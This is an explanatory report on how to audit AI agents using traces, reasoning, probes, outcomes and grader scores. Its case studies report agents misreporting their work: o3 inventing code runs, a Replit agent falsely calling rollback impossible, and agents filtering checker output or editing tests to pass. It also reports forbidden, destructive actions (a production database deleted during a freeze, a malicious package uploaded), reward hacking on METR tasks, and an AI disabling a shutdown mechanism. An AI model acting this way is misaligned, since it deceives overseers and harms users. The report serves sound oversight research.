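# Auditing AI agents from several sources of evidence, and what to do when the sources disagree

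## The five kinds of evidence and what each can show

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to repair software, serve customers and search the web, and often nobody watches the individual steps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing an agent as reconstructing its behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking that behaviour against policy and assigning responsibility. In the paper's example, an office agent reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have, and somebody has to find out how that happened.

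An auditor can draw on five sources of evidence about an agent. The final output is what the agent delivers or says at the end, including its account of what it did. The tool trace is the record of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. An internal readout is a measurement computed from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. It usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property in those numbers. The environment outcome is the state of files, databases or other systems after the run, as recorded by someone other than the agent. Auditors often combine the prompts, visible reasoning, tool trace and final output into one file, called the transcript.

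### An invented run: the failing test

Suppose a company's billing program has a suite of 40 automatic tests, each of which compares the output of part of the program with an expected figure. One test fails because the program's total for an invoice with two tax rates doesn't match the expected total. The company asks an agent to fix the program. Over 31 tool calls, the agent edits the function that rounds tax amounts, changes the expected figure in the failing test by one cent, and runs the suite. It then reports that it has corrected a rounding error and that all tests now pass.

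An auditor who arrives afterwards would find roughly this:

| Source | Contents for this run | Who produces the record | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | A closing message: rounding corrected, all tests pass | The agent | The agent, as it writes; later, anyone who can edit the stored transcript |
| Tool trace | 31 calls, both edits among them; the reply to the last test command breaks off after 28 passes | The harness, the software that carries the model's calls to the computer and brings back the replies | Whoever keeps the logs; the agent too, if its terminal reaches them |
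| Visible reasoning | Several paragraphs on rounding, nothing on the changed figure in the test | The model | The model's provider, which may shorten or withhold the text; whoever keeps the transcript |
| Internal readout | A deception probe at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, during the closing message | Someone with access to the activations, usually the developer | The same party, which also picks the probe and its alarm threshold |
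| Environment outcome | The files after the run; in the auditor's fresh test run 39 tests pass and one, for refunds, fails | The auditor, on a separate machine | The agent, until the auditor copies the files; anyone else with access before then |

The company also has a score for the run, which is "pass". A score is an automatic grader's judgment of the environment outcome, and it can be wrong. Here the grader ran only the test that had failed at the start, with the expected figure that the agent had written into it.

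The closing message and the score agree, the fresh run contradicts the message, and the trace stops at the point where it would have helped. A few more checks can resolve much of this, but an auditor needs to know what each source can show before choosing them.

### What each source is good for

The final output is the best evidence of what the agent claimed, and many users read nothing else. Its typical failure is a false report of the agent's own work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and compared each with the record of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Such claims usually have real work behind them. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a start-up test against a mock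 client that passed in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The test had never used the actual services, and the plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

A report counts toward that 37% if even one of its claims goes beyond the records, so the figure shouldn't be read as a rate of lying. Outright pretence seems much rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes an experiment in which fourteen agent configurations worked in small repositories, each containing a shortcut that would make the job look finished. In twelve runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut; OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice.

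The tool trace shows what the agent did and in what order. It contains both text from the agent, such as tool inputs, and text returned by the environment, which *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) keeps separate. In the test-repair run, the agent's command to run the suite proves only that it asked for the tests to be run, while the 28 passes were returned by the environment. Returned text can be enough to show that an agent's report is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) covers 300 failed coding requests. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had named a test that the grader later failed, and the last mention of that test was still a failure, so anyone reading the trace could have seen the problem before the grader ran.

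Traces fail as evidence when parts of the output are missing. The harness causes some of these gaps, as in the output that breaks off after 28 passes, and the agent can cause others. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered a code checker's output down to the lines containing the word "Checked" and then announced that everything was clean. The remaining line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

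An agent may write down its considerations in its visible reasoning as it works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that intent often appears there before any action reflects it, and sometimes no action ever does. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly leaves the same final output as an agent that never considered it. The typical failure of this evidence is that the agent leaves out a reason. The test-repair agent wrote at length about rounding but didn't mention the figure it changed. It may have worked out the tax by hand and found the old figure wrong, or it may have just wanted the test to pass, and nothing it wrote favours either explanation.

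Internal readouts are most useful when the transcript can't contain the answer to the auditor's question, even in principle. *Telling FIBS* (2026) constructs such cases. The researchers took exam questions on which a model gave the same answer in all ten neutral tries, used a hint to push it to a different answer, and dropped any response that mentioned the hint's "answer key". The experiment tests whether a probe can detect that the model had answered differently before, which a reader can't tell from the remaining responses.

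A probe may respond to something other than the property its makers intended. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's representing or stating that it is probably in a test. She trained them, as is usual, on benchmark questions against ordinary chat prompts, then had ordinary prompts rewritten in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe classed 94.5% of these as evaluation because it had learned to detect the layout. When she trained it on data in which layout and purpose varied separately, the error fell to 7.2%. She used one fairly small model and only linear probes, so the numbers may not carry over to other set-ups, but the concern still applies to them. The 0.8 from the deception probe means little until someone checks how the same probe scores honest closing messages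 written in the same confident tone.

The environment outcome shows whether the job got done. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer "Your flight has been booked." The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This evidence is limited because it shows the environment at only one moment. The refund test fails on the auditor's machine, but she can't tell from that alone whether the agent broke refunds or her machine has a different version of some library.

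Scores can also mislead because a grader can test the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had access to the hidden tests while they worked on a software library. They passed the tests by writing the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, and left the requested library dead or absent. Graders can also score agents too low. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Removing those tasks raised the average rate at which 13 models succeeded on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

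Tests that the agent runs on its own work are a weak substitute for hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software over successive stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, about two percentage points more than the 50.4% pass rate across all stages.

### What happened, why, and what would happen otherwise

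Auditors ask three kinds of question: what happened, why the agent did it, and what it would do in other conditions. For the test-repair run, an auditor might ask whether the refund test had already failed in the agent's last test run, why the agent changed the expected figure, and whether it would have left the figure alone if the company had forbidden edits to the tests.

A source can come close to settling what an agent did but reveal almost nothing about other questions, such as why it did it. The trace contains the exact edit to the expected figure, so there is little doubt about what changed, but an edit like that fits several motives. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such cases, starts from the observation that a concerning action can result from simple confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while working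 on maths problems, although their instructions told them not to. This looked like self-preservation, but two researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, traced it to confusion over whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions made that clear.

In a more serious case, the transcript showed what a model did but did not settle what it believed. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside machines installed it. The transcript records each of these actions. In its visible reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation, and in its first account, on July 30,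 2026, Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In a later assessment, Anthropic regrets having made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic changed its view because of evidence from outside the model's original reasoning. Fresh instances of the same model, shown each tool reply without the earlier context, classified 79% of the replies as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased, though it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Readouts of the model's internal state gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between that state and the model's statements. The reason for the model's behavior therefore remains partly unknown, even though every action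 was recorded.

The original transcript couldn't show what the model would do in other conditions, so the researchers restarted it from chosen points with altered evidence. When they restarted it just before it committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of reruns. Anthropic cautions that edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

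The same is true of milder behaviour. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a framework that changes one component of an agent's set-up at a time, repeats the run many times and logs everything the model receives, without exposing the logger to the agent. Across 3,000 trials with six models and fixed search results, a stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. An auditor reading any single transcript would see the note and the citation but couldn't tell whether the note had caused the citation.

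### Coverage, integrity and faithfulness

Coverage is the share of the relevant events that a source records. The trace has 28 of the 40 results from the agent's last test run, so if those results are the relevant events, its coverage is 70%. A log can record many actions and still omit details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues describe a database call logged without its query or the data it returned. In their example of the office agent's email, the log shows the email but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that a human approved the second, so an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way round them.

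Integrity is the assurance that nobody altered a record during or after its creation. Suppose the harness sends each trace entry to a server the agent can't reach, and links the entries with hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if someone edits the text. The auditor can then be fairly sure that the agent didn't shorten the test output afterward. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest party whose tampering would be detectable. An agent's own narrative gets the lowest grade. Ordinary logs that the provider controls get the next lowest, since they protect against tampering by the agent but not by the provider.

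They also stress that a record can be intact but incomplete. Their example is a service that fingerprinted public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because the readings might have been partial. Of these, 74 had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the reading instrument. A fingerprint of a partial reading can be correct and tamper-proof, but it is evidence only about the first part of the page. The test output that breaks off after 28 passes is also incomplete, and signing it would not recover the other 12 results.

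Faithfulness is the degree to which visible reasoning reflects what produced the answer or action. The test-repair agent's paragraphs on rounding may be fully faithful for its edit to the rounding function. But if the agent changed the expected figure only to make the test pass, its reasoning is unfaithful for that edit, even if the harness preserved the text carefully.

Two sources or reviewers have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same runs. A reviewer is any person or model that reads the sources and gives a judgment. If the auditor gives the transcript to two copies of one model, both may accept the closing message because 28 passes seem to fit it, and the second judgment then adds almost no information. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose judgments were worth roughly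 two independent votes. Relying on a shared record has a similar effect. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has ten modules that all take the execution trace as their only input, so an event missing from the trace is missing for all ten.

Ground truth is the fact that an audit tries to establish, or a record that the auditor treats as settling it. To decide whether all 40 tests pass on the delivered program, the auditor might treat her own fresh run of the tests as ground truth, once she has ruled out a difference between the machines. Whether the invoice total is correct depends on the tax rules, and the test's expected figure is only a stand-in for them. This report uses six cases from 2025 and 2026 to test the claim that no source is ground truth for every question.

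## An agent's report against its tool record: the investigation of pre-release o3

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in April 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, tested an earlier version and published its findings that month in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model often claimed to have done things it hadn't. Many of these claims were about running code, although Transluce had given the model no tool for running it.

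The researchers wrote some of the prompts and built an investigator agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to converse with o3 and try to elicit the behaviour. They then searched the conversations with automatic classifiers and with Docent, Transluce's program for finding patterns in large sets of transcripts. Some of the false claims included details of the computer o3 had supposedly used. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the numbers into its answer.

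Transluce called the fabrications frequent. It also found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. This comparison is probably more informative than any single rate. An investigator that tries to provoke a behaviour will find more of it than ordinary users would, and the rate it finds depends on how hard it tries.

### The prime number

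One conversation began with a request for a random prime number. The model gave a very long number and claimed to have generated it in Python and checked that it was prime. When the user asked how, the model described the code and the run. The user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. The model still claimed to have run the code, but said it had made a mistake copying the number from the terminal to the chat. When the user asked for the real prime, the model said it was lost because the Python session had closed.

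Simple arithmetic refutes the first version of this story. Any working test for primes would have rejected a multiple of 3, so the number in the chat can't be one that passed. But a program could have produced a real prime that somebody then copied wrongly, and a closed session would explain why nobody can see the original. By the end of the conversation, nobody could tell from the number whether any code had run. The set-up of the test refutes the claim that it had, because the model had no terminal to copy from.

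### Why the model might do this

Transluce considered several familiar causes of false claims. Language models hallucinate, they tend to go along with what a user seems to expect, and training can reward answers that merely look good to a grader. None of these explains why the o-series models made more false claims than the GPT models, so Transluce added explanations specific to how OpenAI trains and runs the o-series.

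One possible explanation is that training rewards correct final answers, so a model gets nothing for admitting it can't do a task but sometimes gets the reward by guessing. Another is that conditions changed between training and testing. A model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may keep behaving as though it had one, and imagining a program's output may even help it on some problems. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists web browsing and Python among the released o3's tools, which fits this second explanation but doesn't test it.

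The last explanation is that the o-series models couldn't see their own reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked how o3 had arrived at its previous answer, the model no longer had the reasoning that might have shown how, and it may have made up something plausible. This could account for its claims about the copying error and the closed session. It is a weaker explanation for o3's first claim to have run Python, which came before anyone asked about an earlier turn.

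Transluce presented these as hypotheses and didn't run experiments to separate them. Its comparison between model families can't separate them either, because the o-series models differ from the GPT models both in their training and in how they handle past reasoning. To test the memory explanation directly, researchers could leave the earlier reasoning in place and check whether the made-up details became rarer. Even then, the reasoning might omit what had produced the answer.

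The model may also have been playing the part of a human helper. A programmer who sends someone a large prime has usually run a script on a real laptop, so a model that imitates programmers might claim to have done the same without any plan to deceive. The tool record shows that the claim was false, but not whether it was a deliberate lie.

### When a missing call refutes a claim

When an agent says it ran code, a missing tool call disproves the claim only if the trace covers every way the agent could have run it. Transluce's case against o3 is strong because the model could only return text, so no tool call could have gone unrecorded.

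The same conversation in the released version of ChatGPT would have been weaker evidence. According to OpenAI, the released models use tools inside their chains of thought, for example running Python to analyse data. Users don't see the full chain of thought, so code could have run without a visible call in the chat. To rule that out, an auditor would need OpenAI's own record of the calls.

An agent with a terminal has even more ways to run tests without calling them directly. It can start a script that runs them later, save a file in a project where every save triggers them, or hand the work to a second agent with a separate log. Before treating a missing call as proof that the tests never ran, an auditor has to list these possibilities and find out which ones the trace would have recorded.

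If the trace covers only some of the agent's actions, the absence of an action from it is still evidence that the action didn't happen, and that evidence is stronger when the trace covers more. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that an agent ran a test or didn't, and that the trace records 70% of such runs. Out of 100 cases in which the agent ran the test, 30 would leave no record, as would all 100 cases in which it didn't. So if the trace contains no run, the chance that there was one is 30 out of 130, or about 23%. With 95% coverage, the chance falls to about 5%. With full coverage it falls to zero, and with no coverage it stays at 50%.

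The auditor needs to know whether the record covers the particular kind of event in question. In the invented test-repair run, the trace held all 31 tool calls but only 28 of the 40 results from the last test command. If the agent had also claimed to have run a code checker, and none of the 31 calls ran one, the auditor could reject the claim once she had ruled out the indirect routes. But she couldn't conclude anything from the fact that the refund test was missing from the 28 results, because the output broke off for reasons unrelated to whether that test passed.

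All of this assumes that nobody has changed the trace, but some records of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face had been changed.

### A claim that the user could test: the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system.

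The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a July 19 post in which he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

An auditor needed to know about the model's tools to refute o3's prime-number story, because the story was about a past event. But the Replit agent's claim was about what the system could still do, so it could be tested on the system itself. One successful rollback was enough to prove the agent wrong, whereas a failed attempt would have proved less, because Lemkin might have chosen the wrong restore point or made some other mistake.

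Lemkin wrote in his own post that the rollback succeeded, and his account is more direct evidence than Fortune's report that he recovered the data "manually". The difference matters because, if he had rebuilt the data by hand, the agent could have been right that the rollback function wouldn't work.

Replit's documentation also suggested that a rollback might restore the data. A guide quoted by The Stack describes a rollback as returning an app to an earlier checkpoint, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". But the guide applies this to the development environment, and the agent had deleted production data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases only after the incident. So Lemkin had good reason to try the rollback, but he couldn't tell from the guide whether it would restore his data.

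The same sentence in the guide matters to auditors because, if a rollback also resets the conversation with the agent, testing the agent's claim may erase the record of that claim. An auditor should copy the conversation and the damaged database to another machine before trying a rollback. She should also compare the restored rows with records from elsewhere, because a full table would not show that the real data was back. Lemkin had complained that the agent covered up bugs with fake data, and The Register describes a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

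The rollback doesn't explain why the agent was wrong. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In its confession, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when database queries came back empty. Masad, who had access to the system, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. But the only evidence for the panic is the agent's own statement, and the agent had been wrong about the rollback. NDTV reports that Masad promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened.

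### Four mismatches between actions and evidence

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* offers a way to look for such conflicts systematically. Its method splits the user's goal into small requirements and asks three yes-or-no questions about each requirement at each step:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Does the agent's own text, such as its notes or tool inputs, support it?
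- Does anything returned by the environment support it?

Every "yes" must cite a specific place in the trace. The three answers can combine in eight ways, and the paper counts four of these as mismatches. The examples below illustrate the mismatches using the requirement that all 40 tests pass in the invented test-repair run.

| Mismatch | Treated as settled | Support in the agent's own text | Support from the environment | Example |
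|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | Yes | No | No | The agent moves on to its closing message with no sign that the tests passed |
| Missed internal evidence | No | Yes | No | The agent has noted that all tests pass, then keeps looking for a failure |
| Missed external evidence | No | No | Yes | The output shows 40 passes, and the agent keeps editing |
| Missed recognition | No | Yes | Yes | Both the notes and the output show success, and the agent keeps editing |

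Only the ungrounded category resembles what o3 did. In the other three, the agent has evidence for something but doesn't act on it, which wastes effort but doesn't mislead the user about finished work.

The scheme has two weaknesses for an audit of false reports. It treats a requirement as properly supported if the agent's own text supports it, even when nothing from the environment does. An agent that wrote "I tested the number and it is prime" in its notes could pass because of that sentence. The scheme also has no separate value for evidence against a requirement. If the agent announces success after a test fails, the label is "ungrounded", as it would be if no test had run. An auditor can fix both problems by accepting only environment evidence for claims about actions, and by recording whether that evidence is missing or contradicts the claim.

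The researchers applied the method to agents that answered research questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. Human annotators independently worked through 32 of the traces, and the method recovered 81.6% of their entries under a strict count. A language model that filled in the same form in a single pass recovered 6.1%. The method recovered 64.4% on eight traces that showed no explicit calls to external tools, though that is a small sample.

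In the same study, the researchers asked a model to read a trace and summarize it directly. Human raters gave these summaries 73% positive ratings for completeness but rejected 46% as unfaithful to the trace. Auditors therefore need to check a model's summary of a tool record against the record itself, just as they would check the agent's own closing message.

### Wrong answers despite contradicting evidence

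*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a trace contains evidence against an agent's answer. The study tested three openly available models on multiple-choice questions, with Python and a Wikipedia search as tools. GPT-5 labelled 13,390 traces by how the tool evidence related to the model's final answer. It saw the question, the model's answer and the trace, but no answer key, so it had roughly the same information as an outside auditor.

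Of these traces, 5,725 ended in a wrong answer. The tool evidence contradicted the answer in 1,964 of them (34.3%) and was irrelevant in 1,550 (27.1%). In 2,098 (36.6%), the evidence seemed to support the wrong answer, so a careful reader of the trace would probably have accepted that answer. Comparing the answer with the tool record could have flagged about a third of the errors. The usefulness of this check also depends on how many of the 7,665 correct traces it would flag.

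Of the 1,964 wrong answers with contradicting evidence, the models gave 1,945 (99.0%) with high confidence. To measure confidence, Zhao and colleagues made the model pick one answer option and recorded the probability it gave to each. They call this a probe, but unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read the model's activations. Confidence is the probability of the option the model had chosen as its answer, and they counted 0.8 or above as high. It measures how likely the model is to repeat its answer, so it can be 0.99 even if the model took no account of the contradiction.

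One of their examples shows that the model's stated probability may have little to do with the tool's output. The question was how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85. The correct option combined two statements, that the answer is 98,770 and that it equals the number of ways to choose 3 items from 85. Before using a tool, the model gave this option a probability of 0.99. A Python calculation then confirmed both statements. The model switched to an option with only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct, and gave that option a probability of 0.99.

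Human experts also examined 240 of the wrong traces. In the largest group, the model had taken in contradicting evidence without changing course. This group made up 34.6% of the traces, close to GPT-5's figure. The experts agreed only moderately on these categories, and the shares ranged from 16.2% to 55.0% across models.

Confidence carries some information when an auditor has two runs to compare. For one model, the researchers looked at 6,975 questions that it answered differently with and without tools. Choosing the run with the more concentrated probabilities gave the correct answer 37.7% of the time, against 28.2% for a random choice. Both runs were wrong in 43.7% of cases, so the rule picked the correct answer in about two thirds of the cases where one of the runs had it. That is far too weak to overrule a tool record.

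In another experiment relevant to what happens when someone challenges an agent, the researchers added a misleading clue to questions that a model had answered correctly and confidently. When they presented the clue as the report of an external tool, the models switched to a different answer in 49.8% of cases on average. When they presented the same clue as something the model's earlier reasoning might have overlooked, the rate rose to 69.2%. A warning that tools can be wrong lowered it to 19.1%. The questions came from cases in which a model had already gone wrong after using a tool, so these rates are higher than one should expect in general.

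Still, the experiment suggests that asking an agent to reconsider is a poor way to check whether its first statement was true. A model may abandon a correct answer because of how the question is worded, and o3 kept to a false one when the user objected. If an agent retracts a claim or confesses to something, the auditor needs to check this new final output against the tool record or the environment, like the first one.

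## Scores against transcripts: GPT-5.6 Sol and the SWE-bench audits

Most published figures on what AI agents can do come from automatic graders, which usually don't take the transcript into account. In 2026, METR found that a new model had passed many tasks without solving them as intended, and OpenAI found that many tests in a benchmark it had helped to build rejected correct solutions.

### False passes in METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

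METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human experts' working time) at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the horizon of models such as o3 at around 110 minutes.

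In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, than by any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The grader passes a correct submission in such a run, but the pass doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem.

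METR has to find these runs in the transcripts. It normally makes six independent runs of each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide which scores to change.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that cheating is sometimes easy to recognise because the model describes its strategy, but that in other cases a reviewer must know the task and read the code closely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the raw chain of thought, which should have helped with the easier cases. The rate of cheating that reviewers detect still depends on how well the model hides it. METR warns that it could become more worried about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because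 the model might have learned to avoid detection.

Reviewers must also decide what counts as cheating. In one case from 2025, an agent tried to write code to read the answers to its task, but there were no answers to read. METR classed this as reward hacking, which means pursuing the score instead of the task, but doubted whether it was really cheating. Agents can be wrong about their graders, as they were in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and a futile attempt to cheat doesn't affect the result. If the agent then solves the task properly, marking the run as a failure makes its score too low.

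### Three ways to count the same runs

METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating runs differently. Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied assumption about these runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed all of them |
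| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well as in its other runs on tasks of that length |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published | The model would have succeeded in all of them |

The lowest estimate is roughly the same as the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

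Discarding the disputed runs can bias the result. Suppose an agent makes 60 runs on tasks that take an expert 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in 15, fails honestly in 15 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure and 75% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the 30 cheating runs, the rate is 15 out of 30, or 50%.

That 50% is right only if the agent would have succeeded in half of the discarded runs. An agent that cheats mainly when it's stuck would have done worse, so discarding those runs makes it look more capable than it is. But an agent might also cheat wherever it finds a loophole, even on tasks it could easily have done, and then discarding the runs could make it look less capable than it is. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which is happening, but could get some evidence by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again.

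If an agent cheats in all six runs of a task, discarding those runs also leaves no data on that task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks. The fitted curve then depended on shorter tasks and the few long ones that remained, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The estimate depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and the suite has few tasks long enough to correct a bad assumption. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far above that limit. The 11.3-hour estimate is below it, but its interval extends to 40 hours.

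The 11.3-hour figure isn't a safe minimum either. Any cheating that the reviewers missed still counts as success, which would make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because the model might have solved some of the flagged tasks honestly. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A different set-up might therefore have given a different horizon for the same model.

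Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This seems reasonable, but those scores came from the model's developer and could contain false passes too. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

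Publishing all three estimates was much more useful than publishing only the standard one. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not have known that one scoring decision could change the estimate more than twentyfold. But METR's post doesn't give the number of runs METR flagged. Ideally an evaluator would publish that number for each task, so that readers could see which tasks cause the difference and try scoring the flagged runs another way.

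Cheating doesn't always affect scores this much. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations. It found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and at least 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Shares this small would barely change a benchmark's average score, but the same number of false passes on METR's few longest tasks could change a time horizon a great deal.

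### False failures in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the developers fixed it, and has to change the code. It doesn't see the tests used to grade its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that everything else still works. The model solves the problem only if its code passes all of them.

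OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had unfair tests and vague problem descriptions. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many of those 500 problems were also unsound.

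For this audit, OpenAI ran o3 on the problems 64 times and picked out 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked any issue they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular implementation. In a problem from the code-checking tool Pylint, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A model can fix the problem completely and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that wasn't in the description. For instance, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in one change. The benchmark's description covers only one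 of them, but its tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and failed the other tests. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. But the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems that o3 had trouble with, and tests that reject correct solutions are one reason a model has trouble. Since o3 consistently passed the other 362, their tests can't reject correct solutions very often. They might accept incorrect ones, but an audit of hard problems isn't a good way to find out.

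The faults make a benchmark score hard to interpret. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 problems. The model could have solved anywhere from 322 (77%) of the 418 sound problems, if it passed all 82 faulty ones, to 404 (about 97%), if it failed them all. OpenAI had noticed that the best scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the dataset. That can't be determined from a score near the ceiling that the faulty problems impose.

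### How a faulty test can also produce false passes

A test that checks for a detail missing from the problem description rejects most correct solutions, but a model that has already learned the detail can pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1. It then implemented the parameter, expecting the hidden tests to check for it.

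OpenAI therefore tested whether models had seen the benchmark in training. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had access to the developers' fix, so a separate model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the fix or specific details of the problem's text word for word. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training.

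This makes the faulty problems especially misleading for comparing models. A capable model that wasn't trained on the fix will tend to fail them, while a weaker model that has memorized it can pass. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

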